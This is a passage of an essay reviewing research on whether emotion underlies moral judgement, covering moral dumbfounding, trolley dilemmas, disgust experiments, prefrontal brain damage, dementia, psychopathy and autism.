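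In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they believed the act was harmless, thought that harmless acts are not wrong, and still condemned it. Of 53 students, 14 held both beliefs, and four of these condemned the act. After follow-up interviews, only one still counted as dumbfounded. Students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn the siblings, but this link was no longer reliable once the researchers took into account whether students believed the relationship would survive.

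McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, reply that people may endorse a reason that played no part in their judgement. They imagine a man who doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend mentions that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, he eagerly agrees, but the crowd was not his reason. In their own study of 110 people, 20 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Applying Royzman's criteria to this study left only 14 people in the analysis, none of them dumbfounded. But the criteria also excluded 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, on the grounds that they had a reason to condemn it.

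McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words. Of the 52 people left, eight were dumbfounded. This criterion may err in the opposite direction, because people can rely on a reason they have trouble putting into words. Dumbfounding probably occurs, but much less often than the original interviews suggested.

Moral dumbfounding also seems to occur with acts that aren't disgusting. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave four stories to 42 Chinese students and 181 Indian participants. About half of each group were dumbfounded by at least one story. Among the Indian participants, 18% were dumbfounded by the incest story, 26% by a story about pushing someone off a bridge to save five people, and 11% by the Heinz dilemma. Disgust is unlikely to explain the last two.

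People who condemn Julie and Mark may also be thinking about risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has harmed nobody, but most people still think the drive was wrong. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, changed Julie and Mark into first cousins and asked some people to read about three ways the act could have caused harm. These people rated its wrongness at 5.04 out of 7, compared with 4.57 among people who read about irrelevant changes, such as a holiday in Switzerland. The difference is small, but it shows that people's verdicts respond to a reason. Emotion may still play a part, because thinking about possible harm may itself upset people, and in an earlier experiment with the same story, wrongness ratings correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61).

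Haidt has better evidence that people reach verdicts without first finding reasons. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of teaching notes, quotes a description of a later experiment in which he and Bjorklund gave some people a distracting task during the interview. Distracted people were more likely to run out of reasons, but the task did not change their verdicts. If they had based their verdicts on the reasons they gave, the distraction should have affected both.

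A person who can't give reasons for a moral judgement isn't necessarily relying on emotion. Native English speakers know that "the red big bus" sounds wrong, though most of them can't state the rule and feel little emotion about it. Some psychologists, including Marc Hauser, have suggested that people have a similar "moral grammar", a set of unconscious rules about who intended and caused what. Someone using such rules could be just as unable to explain their judgement as someone overcome by revulsion.

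### The switch and the footbridge

Greene's theory is more directly about emotion. He developed it to explain why people respond differently to two sacrificial dilemmas, hypothetical cases in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch dilemma, a runaway train is about to kill five workers. You can pull a lever to send it down a siding, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the train. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but people approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man.

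Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good. They call refusing "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong even if they do more good. According to Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing someone to his death causes a quick emotional reaction against it, and people approve only if slower deliberation overrides that reaction. The thought of pulling a lever causes less emotion, so deliberation usually prevails.

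In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they responded to 60 dilemmas, in two experiments with nine people each. They divided the moral dilemmas into "personal" ones like the footbridge and "impersonal" ones like the switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity than impersonal ones in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, which earlier research had associated with emotion, and less activity in areas associated with working memory. In the second experiment, people took longer to approve of an act in a personal dilemma than to reject it. The researchers interpreted the delay as the time needed to overcome an emotional response.

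Greene and colleagues measured brain activity and response times and inferred emotion from them. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that Greene's team compared scans across types of dilemma, not types of answer, so the scans could not show that people who approve use different parts of the brain from people who refuse. The brain areas involved are also weak evidence of emotion, because each has several functions. The areas Greene linked to emotion belong to a network that is also active when people's minds wander or when they hold details in memory.

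The difference in response times depended on a few odd dilemmas. In 2009, McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that nearly everyone had rejected the proposed act in some of the personal cases. Acts with so little justification are easy to reject quickly, and these fast refusals had made approval look slow by comparison. The predicted pattern disappeared when McGuire and colleagues removed the cases that fewer than 5% of people approved.

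Later experiments tested whether utilitarian answers need more deliberation. In 2008 Greene's group had people answer dilemmas while watching for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts. However, it did not make utilitarian answers less common. Tinghög and colleagues later tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither an extra task nor time pressure changed how often participants chose to sacrifice someone.

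Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then for a considered one. If deliberation has to overcome emotion, people should often begin by rejecting the sacrifice and then change their minds. Only about 11% of the pairs of answers followed this pattern, while in about 74% both answers were utilitarian. When people favoured the sacrifice after thinking about it, they had usually favoured it from the start.

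Greene can still cite the finding that patients with vmPFC damage approve of pushing the man more often than other people do. But the response times and the experiments with extra tasks give little support to the idea that deontological verdicts are quick and emotional while utilitarian ones are slow and reasoned.

### Does the method assume the answer?

Quinlan and Cohen also object to the labels. Suppose 50 out of 100 people pull the lever, and a researcher reports that 50 people reasoned in a utilitarian way and 50 in a deontological way. This report rests on three assumptions:

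- Exclusivity: people use only these two ways of deciding. In fact some might answer at random or ask what a decent person would do.
- Prescription: each way of deciding always leads to the same answer. In fact someone who cares only about consequences might refuse to push the man because a world in which strangers do such things would be frightening.
- Infallibility: neither process makes mistakes. In fact someone might try to save the most lives and get it wrong.

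If researchers use people's answers to moral dilemmas to identify the processes behind them, they cannot also use those answers as evidence that the processes exist. The test materials were also flawed. Five professional philosophers examined one version of Greene's set of dilemmas and found that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

Quinlan and Cohen are right that a person's answer does not reveal how they reached it. They go too far in calling the theory unfalsifiable, since its predictions about time pressure and extra tasks were clear enough to be proved wrong. They prefer a theory in which people compare how much they value each option, deciding quickly if the values are far apart and slowly if they are close. They report that this model accounts for over 90% of the variation in experimental data. It explains people's reluctance to push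 the man as a bias towards doing nothing. But that bias also needs an explanation, and horror at the thought of pushing him is an obvious candidate.

Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, keep a role for emotion but drop the two systems. They draw on an earlier experiment in which they and their colleagues rewrote Greene's dilemmas to control for other features that affect judgements, such as whether the death is intended, whether it could be avoided and who benefits. Participants rated each act from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). In both personal and impersonal dilemmas, they responded faster when their ratings were near either end of the scale than when they were near the middle.

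Christensen and Gomila conclude that people slow down and reason when considerations conflict. If one consideration clearly wins, they answer quickly, whichever it is. They illustrate such a conflict with a 2002 German case in which a kidnapper would not reveal where he had hidden an 11-year-old boy, who might have been freezing to death. The police officer in charge had strong feelings and serious reasons on both sides, and he deliberated for a long time before ordering a subordinate to threaten the kidnapper with torture.

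This account fits the data better than the idea of a race between emotion and reason. It is also closer to Haidt's view than it looks, because he too expects people to reason mainly when their intuitions conflict. The response times don't prove it, however, because people answer slowly whenever they are unsure, and a slow answer might come from careful reasoning or from indecision.

The same experiment gives some support to the emotional explanation. People were more likely to refuse to do harm in dilemmas that a separate group rated as more emotionally arousing. But personal dilemmas were rated no more arousing than impersonal ones, so physical contact does not seem to cause the emotion.

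### Disgust, dirt and comedy

Several well-known experiments used incidental emotion to test whether feelings change moral verdicts.

In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. People judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained their word. In one story, a student representative chose discussion topics that would interest both students and professors, which was not wrong. Some people who felt disgust became suspicious of him anyway, although the average rating stayed close to "not wrong at all".

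In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues exposed some people to a foul-smelling spray and sat others at a filthy desk. The people exposed to the spray made harsher moral judgements than people in clean surroundings. At the desk, only those who said they paid close attention to their bodily sensations were harsher.

In 2006, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed 79 people either a five-minute comedy clip, meant to cheer them up, or a dull documentary. About a quarter of those who saw the comedy then approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who saw the documentary. The two groups' answers to the switch dilemma did not differ. Greene's theory predicts this pattern if amusement weakens the horror of pushing him. But the sample was small, so the difference on the footbridge dilemma depends on a handful of answers.

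The evidence that disgust makes moral judgements harsher has weakened. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of more than 50 experiments and found only a slight effect (d = 0.11), according to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted person about 53% of the time. The effect vanished (d = −0.01) when Landy and Goodwin corrected for publication bias. Such corrections are uncertain, but even the uncorrected effect is too small to explain most moral intuitions.

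A large replication points the same way. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported that, in an experiment with 57 people, those who drank something bitter judged moral wrongs more harshly. In 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people in total. The combined effects were smaller than the original ones, and none was clearly different from zero. One of their analyses found harsher judgements after the bitter drink when it was compared with water, but not when it was compared with a sweet drink.

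Disgust is also only one emotion, and others may have different effects. Christensen and Gomila describe a 2012 experiment by Ugazio and colleagues in which inducing disgust made people less willing to sacrifice someone, while inducing anger made them more willing. Christensen and Gomila's explanation is that disgust tends to make people withdraw and anger tends to make them confrontational. If they are right, emotion can favour either answer to a sacrificial dilemma, so a utilitarian answer need not reflect a lack of feeling.

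These experiments count against the idea that unrelated feelings regularly produce moral judgements. They are weaker evidence about integral emotion. A governor who notices a bad smell in the office may realise that it has nothing to do with the prisoner and ignore it. Pity for the prisoner is harder to set aside because it is a response to his suffering, which is relevant.

### Intuition as learning

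The philosopher Peter Railton argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) that emotion can produce an intuition that is still based on reasons, contrary to what most of this debate assumes. In his view, the brain's affective system is a sophisticated learning system that estimates how likely and how valuable different outcomes are, and updates these estimates with experience. People feel the results as ease, unease or attraction. An experienced lawyer may sense that a jury is losing patience and change her approach before she can say what she noticed. Her feeling is quick, and she didn't reason her way to it, but it responds to good reasons for changing course.

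Railton thinks people learn about social and moral life in the same way, so that their intuitions can become "attuned" to reasons they cannot state. He compares Julie and Mark's incest to a case in which siblings play Russian roulette once, come to no harm and feel closer afterwards. Hardly anyone would excuse these siblings because it ended well, since they took a terrible risk and were lucky. People who condemn the incest may have sensed a similar risk, as Stanley and colleagues' results suggest.

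Railton also tried new versions of the footbridge dilemma on his students. In one, you can save the five workers by beckoning to a man across the track, who will trustingly step in front of the train. Most students rejected this, although it involves no pushing. In another, you can stop a suicide bomber on a bus by shoving a passenger into him, so that both fall out and die. Most students accepted this. Railton suggests that people sense what sort of person would do such a thing and whether they could trust that person. These were classroom polls, not controlled experiments, but the results are hard to explain as a simple reflex against killing with one's hands.

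An intuition can only be as good as the experience behind it. A governor who never finds out what happened to the prisoners may feel just as confident as one who has seen many applications and learned the outcomes, but with much less reason. Someone who grew up among bigots may have learned their prejudices in the same way that others learned to notice cruelty. Railton's account shows that a quick feeling can be evidence, but not that any particular intuition is right. How good the evidence is depends on how the person acquired the feeling.

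### Fast, emotional and unreasoned

Speed, emotion and lack of reasoning are different properties of a judgement, and researchers need different methods to detect them. Response times measure speed, while skin conductance and arousal ratings are rough measures of emotion. Dumbfounding interviews test whether people can state reasons for their judgement, but people may have reasons they can't state.

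Speed, emotion and lack of deliberation often do not all occur together in a moral judgement. A customer who gets too much change and calmly hands back the extra has judged quickly, with little emotion. A family may spend a week deciding whether to withdraw a parent's life support, and think carefully about what the parent would have wanted while grieving. An auditor may become furious about a fraud only after months of tracing payments, in which case the anger depends on the reasoning.

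Haidt has good evidence that many moral judgements are fast and that people often find their reasons afterwards. The evidence that emotion produces these judgements is much weaker, and it does not establish the second step of the argument against automation, that flexible moral judgement needs emotion. Railton's account and the idea of a moral grammar lead to different predictions about someone who loses their emotions as an adult. If moral intuitions come from unconscious rules about intention and cause, as the moral grammar account holds, that person should keep them. If feelings carry what people have learned about right and wrong, as Railton's account holds, the person should still be able to recite the rules but should lose the sense of when something is wrong.

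## What happens to moral judgement when emotion is impaired?

Researchers can't remove a person's emotions for an experiment, so they study people whose emotions are already impaired. Adults with damage to the vmPFC are especially useful because, like Elliot, they mostly keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but feel little compassion, shame or guilt. Studying them can help to decide between the moral grammar account, which predicts that their moral judgement will be intact, and Railton's, which predicts that it will be impaired.

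### Six patients and fifty scenarios

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six people with damage to both sides of the vmPFC. Four had suffered a burst aneurysm, and surgeons had removed tumours from the other two. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. All six had weak skin responses to emotional pictures. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the hypothesis rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and family reports, and found five of them severely impaired in all three. The comparison groups were 12 healthy people and 12 people with brain damage outside the areas thought important for emotion.

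Everyone read 50 scenarios and answered yes or no to questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen scenarios raised no moral issue, 11 were impersonal dilemmas like the switch, and 21 were personal dilemmas like the footbridge. Ten other people had rated how emotional the proposed acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. The personal acts averaged 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0.

The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much as everyone else did, and differed only on some of the personal ones. In eight personal scenarios, which the researchers called low-conflict, the comparison groups refused almost unanimously, and all six patients refused every time. One of these was abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The other 13 personal scenarios were high-conflict, such as smothering your baby to save a number of people. Here the patients' odds of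 saying yes were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of saying yes, for example, a patient would have a 54% chance. In all 13 scenarios, a larger share of the patients said yes than of either comparison group.

Koenigs and colleagues think most people feel a strong aversion to smothering the baby, which competes with the thought of the lives that smothering it would save. The patients lack this aversion, so they fall back on rules they still know, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. When only one of these rules applies, they answer normally. The researchers conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in a limited class of dilemmas, and that the damage causes no general loss of moral judgement.

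People with severely blunted guilt and empathy can still tell that they shouldn't abandon a baby for convenience, even though the low-conflict scenarios were about as emotional as the high-conflict ones. Their answers to the high-conflict scenarios are less fully explained. In those scenarios, the rule against harming people conflicts with the rule about saving them, and it isn't clear why someone without emotion should favour saving them.

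*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two more studies, from other laboratories, in which patients with vmPFC damage were unusually willing to harm one person for the benefit of many. It also describes an experiment by Moretto and colleagues that measured skin conductance during such dilemmas. Healthy people with stronger responses were less willing to approve of the harm, while the patients approved of it without producing the response. This result links the patients' unusual answers to a missing bodily reaction more directly than the 2007 experiment did.

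### What else could explain the answers?

The comparison included six patients, and their difference from the healthy group in the high-conflict scenarios barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). Other laboratories have found similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. "Would you smother the baby?" is about what people would do, not whether it would be right, so a patient might answer "yes" while believing that it was wrong. Because "yes" always meant acting, a patient who was readier to act in general would also have looked utilitarian. That readiness can't be the whole explanation, since the patients were no readier than other people to abandon the baby or to act in the non-moral scenarios.

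The patients also still show emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like anger. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage dulls patients' concern for others but makes them short-tempered when someone frustrates them. This matches how the patients behave in daily life, but a theory is harder to disprove if it can explain a result by either too little emotion or too much.

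The vmPFC does more than produce emotion. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) reviewed research on patients with vmPFC damage and listed problems with valuing options, thinking about the future, imagining how the past might have gone differently, and remembering accurately. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, note that researchers have not settled what the region contributes to judgements about moral dilemmas. It might generate an emotion, regulate one, or combine it with other considerations to reach a verdict.

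One of these alternatives, that the patients approve of smothering the baby because they can't picture it vividly, looks unlikely. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, compared these patients with people who have damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming and recalling detailed memories. Patients with vmPFC damage seem to have trouble picturing how a long event unfolds, while patients with hippocampal damage struggle to picture even a single scene. If a weak imagination made people more willing to cause harm, the patients with hippocampal damage should be the most willing, but the two kinds of damage have opposite effects on moral decisions.

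Dementia also helps separate emotion from thinking in general. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia begins with changes in personality, conduct and emotion, whereas Alzheimer's disease usually begins with memory loss. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, of which 12 included people with this form of frontotemporal dementia and seven included people with Alzheimer's. The people with frontotemporal dementia tended to give utilitarian answers and had less empathy. Those with Alzheimer's usually kept their aversion to harming others even as their memory and reasoning declined. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, patients with less aversion to harming others also had thinner cortex in and around the right vmPFC.

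Many of the studies were small, and frontotemporal dementia also damages other regions involved in emotion, so we can't use it to isolate what the vmPFC does. But a general decline in intelligence doesn't affect moral judgement in the same way as a disease that blunts emotion.

### Attempted murder

Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment that avoided most of the problems with dilemmas. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked people to judge someone else's action, often in an ordinary setting such as a restaurant. Each story had four versions. For example, a woman puts a white powder in her friend's coffee, believing it is either sugar or poison, and she is either right or wrong. People rated her action from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible).

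The study compared nine patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) with seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people. The vmPFC patients gave normal ratings when a woman neither intended nor caused harm, when she poisoned her friend by accident, and when she did so on purpose. They differed only when she tried to poison her friend and failed, which they considered much more permissible than the other groups did. All nine rated a failed attempt to kill someone as more permissible than killing someone by accident, whereas healthy people usually judge the failed attempt more harshly.

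The patients still rated the failed attempt as worse than innocently putting sugar in the coffee, so they had not simply missed what the woman intended. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, patients with this damage were also about as good as other people at detecting intentions, although earlier studies had given mixed results. The woman's intention seems to have counted for less in the patients' verdicts. One of the studies in Capitani and colleagues' review found the same leniency towards attempted harm in eight people with prefrontal damage and 19 with frontotemporal dementia.

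Young and colleagues think that the patients react normally to harm they can see but feel too little about harm they have to infer, such as a murder that someone planned but didn't commit. The researchers didn't measure emotion during the task, so this explanation relies on earlier tests of such patients. The patients don't seem to judge acts purely by their results, although that simpler explanation would also account for their willingness to sacrifice one person for several. If they judged only by results, they should have judged the accidental poisoning more harshly than other people did, and they didn't.

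This is the best evidence that vmPFC damage changes moral judgement itself, not just people's predictions about their own behaviour. It also counts against a moral grammar that works independently of emotion, since such a grammar is supposed to depend on who intended what. A defender of the grammar could still argue that the damage affects its rules directly.

### When the damage comes early

All of these patients had decades of normal moral experience before their injuries. In 1999 Damasio's laboratory described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as infants. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had a tumour removed from the right frontal lobe at three months. Both seemed to recover fully, and they grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally.

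From the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. She went on to steal from her family, shoplift, lie constantly and attack people. The boy had few difficulties until the age of nine, but as an adult he stole, ran up debts and threatened others. Each had a child and neglected it, and neither showed any guilt. By then, the researchers had studied more than 25 people who had suffered such damage as adults. Few of them stole or were violent, and their bad decisions mostly harmed themselves.

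The two young adults had normal intelligence and played the Iowa card game as badly as patients injured in adulthood. But while Elliot had scored near the top of Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning, they reasoned about moral problems like ten-year-olds, focusing mainly on how to avoid punishment. It seems that they had never fully acquired the moral knowledge that Elliot had but could no longer use.

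Two cases can't establish this, particularly since the injuries differed and extended beyond the vmPFC. Both young adults also did badly on a puzzle that involves planning several moves ahead, so their injuries affected more than emotion. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral* (2014) describes firmer evidence from a later comparison, in which Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to people who had suffered vmPFC damage in childhood or adolescence. Some scenarios set a selfish act against a simple moral rule, such as harming an annoying boss or lying on a résumé. People injured before the age of five approved of these acts most often, followed by those injured between eight and 17. People injured as adults rejected them about as often as healthy people did.

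The people with early damage nearly always approved of lying to protect others from physical harm, which suggests that they cared about other people's welfare, or at least knew that it mattered. They had trouble when other people's welfare conflicted with their own interests. The researchers suggest that children normally come to feel bad about selfish acts through experience. A child who grabs a toy, for example, sees the other child cry and gets scolded by a parent. If early damage prevents this learning, an adult may know the rule but give it little weight.

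### Helping other people

Moral judgement is only useful if people act on it. Until recently, most research on how people behave after vmPFC damage involved single cases or groups of fewer than ten. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle with 30% to 70% of their full strength and earn between two and ten. Half the time the credits went to them, and half the time to a stranger they had met without learning who it was. The credits were worth real money.

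The patients earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, so they weren't generally lazy or weak. But for the stranger, they earned 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than people with other brain damage, because they chose to work less often and squeezed less hard when they did. Damage towards the middle of the brain reduced people's willingness to help, while damage further to the side was associated with greater willingness. This is a reason not to treat "vmPFC damage" as a single condition, and it may explain some of the disagreements between smaller studies.

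To help others, people also have to learn which actions help. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Depending on the round, the winnings went to the player, to a stranger or to nobody. The 28 patients with vmPFC damage learned less well for the stranger than for nobody, a pattern that neither comparison group showed. When playing for the stranger, they chose the better symbol 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance (p = 0.057). Healthy people learned better for themselves than for nobody, but the patients did not, so their difficulty wasn't limited to learning for other people.

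On a questionnaire, the patients rated themselves as no less empathetic than the other groups did. They may have lost empathy but lack insight into their own feelings, or the damage may interfere with learning from rewards in a way that has little to do with empathy.

People may show little empathy because they are bad at sharing other people's feelings or because they don't want to. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy*, expected patients with this damage to avoid empathy. They showed photographs of refugee children to 13 patients, 13 people with other brain damage and 16 healthy people. Before each photograph, people chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% and 37% in the other groups. In a second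 task, people could focus on another person's reaction to a picture or on their own. All three groups chose the other person about a third of the time.

The patients seemed as willing to empathise as healthy people. However, the groups were only large enough to detect a fairly big difference, and the researchers didn't measure how well these patients could empathise. The two groups may also have had different reasons for their choices. Healthy people rated focusing on the refugee children's feelings as harder work than describing the children, which may be why they often avoided it. The patients reported no clear difference in effort, and if the children's feelings hardly moved them, they had less reason to avoid empathising.

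Scheffer and colleagues describe another experiment in which people overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Most people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not. This situation is closer to everyday life than choosing between two tasks on a screen. Together, the experiments suggest that the patients may be willing to think about another person's feelings without being moved to help.

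### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor self-control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Psychopaths have no obvious brain injury, and their traits usually appear early in life. Many philosophers have treated psychopaths as a test of whether someone can understand morality without feeling it.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported an experiment that seemed to show that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventional ones. Most children learn this distinction when they are very young. Talking in class is wrong only because the teacher forbids it, but hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair asked ten psychopathic inmates of British secure hospitals and ten other inmates about acts of both kinds. The psychopaths drew much less of a distinction and were less likely to mention the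 victim's welfare.

Blair found that psychopaths treated talking in class like hitting, as something that would be wrong whatever the teacher said. This is odder than the study's reputation suggests. Blair had expected them to treat both as mere breaches of the rules. The psychopaths were inmates, and those who hoped for release had a reason to condemn everything.

*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2012) used a version of the test that made this strategy less useful, because people had to sort the acts into moral and conventional wrongs. Among 109 prisoners, those with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse. Some psychopathic traits did predict performance, so psychopathy may still make a difference. But the result removes much of the support for the claim that psychopaths can't tell the two kinds of wrong apart.

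Research with other tests has also produced weak or conflicting results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas (r = 0.16) and scored slightly lower on Kohlberg-style tests of moral reasoning (r = 0.10). Psychopathy therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in answers to dilemmas and about 1% of the variation in reasoning. In one early study, psychopaths scored higher than other people on Kohlberg's interview.

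This average could hide larger differences among extreme cases, because some of the studies tested students or members of the public. But in 2010 Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and all three groups showed a similar pattern of answers. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Koenigs and colleagues later found that psychopathic prisoners did give more utilitarian answers, but mainly to impersonal dilemmas, which vmPFC patients answer normally. Psychopathy and vmPFC damage are therefore less alike than their shared lack of guilt would suggest.

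Sacrificial dilemmas may also be too crude to detect what is unusual about psychopaths. Someone might agree to kill one person to save five because they care about the five, because they don't mind breaking a rule against killing, or because they generally prefer acting to doing nothing. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* used dilemmas that can separate these tendencies. Among its 443 participants, those with more psychopathic traits differed mainly in giving less weight to moral norms. They may identify a moral rule as well as anyone and still find it less important when it conflicts with something else.

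### Autism and concern for reasons

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used the example of autism to argue in 2002 that a lack of empathy does not explain why psychopaths behave badly. Many autistic people have difficulty with empathy, in that they find it hard to work out what others are thinking and feeling, but they are often conscientious, sometimes more so than the people around them. They may work out explicitly how to treat others, where most people rely on an immediate sense of how someone feels. Kennett concluded that psychopaths lack a concern to find out what they have reason to do and to act on it. This supports Kant's view of moral motivation over Hume's.

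Kennett's argument depends on what empathy means. Recognising that a colleague is upset is different from minding that she is. Autistic people often have trouble with the first but care a great deal once they know, while psychopaths may read people well enough to manipulate them but not care how they feel. If this is right, autism shows that people can be moral without being good at reading minds, but not that they can be moral without feeling for others. Blair's 1996 finding that autistic children could tell moral rules from conventional ones fits this interpretation.

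Another difficulty is that a concern for reasons may itself be a kind of affect. Someone who is distressed by their own inconsistency, or can't bear to see a rule applied unfairly, has strong feelings about morality. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued that autistic people's moral commitment often comes from a passion for order rather than from cool reasoning. Kennett could answer that, whatever this concern feels like, it influences moral judgement by making people attend to reasons. But then the contrast is between caring about other people and caring about good reasons, not between caring and thinking.

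This helps to explain why intelligence and knowledge of the rules don't guarantee good conduct. Psychopaths can have both, but many seem to lack any strong concern that would make a moral reason outweigh a selfish one. Sympathy may be only one of the concerns that can do this.

### Which claims does the evidence support?

Studies of brain damage and dementia give stronger support than the disgust experiments to the claim that emotion influences moral judgement. The disgust experiments added a feeling unrelated to the case and found little change in judgement. Brain damage and dementia reduce feelings about the case itself, and patients' judgements do change, though only in certain kinds of case. The first premise of the argument against automation, that people with impaired emotion lose flexible moral judgement, is therefore too strong. Most patients injured as adults still make the usual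 judgement about most cases, and nobody has tested them on a wide range of unfamiliar ones.

The contrast between early and late damage supports the claim that people need emotion to learn morality. Psychopathy is evidence against a strong version of this claim, because many people who have felt little guilt or empathy since childhood still learn to recognise moral wrongs. Perhaps children need emotion less to learn which acts are wrong than to learn how much wrongdoing matters. Or psychopaths, who can feel anger and frustration, may have enough emotion left to learn from.

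To show that emotion reveals moral facts, researchers would need cases where people without it get the answer wrong. Attempted murder is a better case than the footbridge dilemma, where philosophers disagree about the right answer and some would say that the patients judge correctly. Hardly anyone thinks that trying to poison a friend is more acceptable than poisoning her by accident. The patients knew what the woman intended but gave it too little weight, which is what we would expect if emotion normally helps people appreciate the importance of facts they already have.

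The evidence on motivation is fairly strong. Patients who will work as hard as anyone for themselves do less for a stranger, and psychopaths often do what they apparently know to be wrong. However, the experiments on effort and learning didn't ask the patients what they thought they ought to do. Researchers need to measure judgement and conduct in the same people, on the same matter, to be sure that judgement is intact and only motivation is missing.

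These results are hardest to reconcile with the claim that emotion is part of moral judgement. People who feel very little guilt or compassion still say it would be wrong to harm someone for convenience. A defender of the claim can reply that these people have some emotion left, or that they are only repeating what others call wrong, as an atheist might explain what counts as a sin. The second reply might fit some psychopaths, but it is less convincing for someone like Elliot, who made sincere moral judgements for decades before his injury and could still give his reasons for them afterwards.

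## Does emotion help people notice what matters in a new situation?

Researchers who test brain-damaged patients usually tell them the facts that matter. The story about the white powder, for instance, states whether the woman thinks it is sugar or poison. In ordinary life people have to notice such facts themselves, and several philosophers think moral judgement depends most on emotion at this step.

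Suppose a dying prisoner meets all the conditions for release to a hospice 90 miles away. On one page of his 200-page file, a nurse mentions that he has no family and that another prisoner has looked after him for two years. No rule covers friendships between prisoners. A governor could easily overlook the nurse's note and not realise that the man would die among strangers if released.

The argument that the governor needs emotion to notice it runs:

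1. No finite set of rules captures everything that can matter morally in a new situation.
2. Nobody can reason about every fact, so something other than reasoning has to select the facts worth reasoning about.
3. In people, emotion makes this selection.
4. Emotion selects the right facts only if upbringing and experience have corrected it.
5. So people need corrected emotions to judge new situations reliably.

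### Why rules run out

The philosopher McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that nobody could reduce a good person's outlook to rules. In his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what each situation requires, which includes noticing when someone's rights matter more than their feelings. A governor who hides a prisoner's prognosis to spare his feelings has been gentle but not kind, because the man has a right to know.

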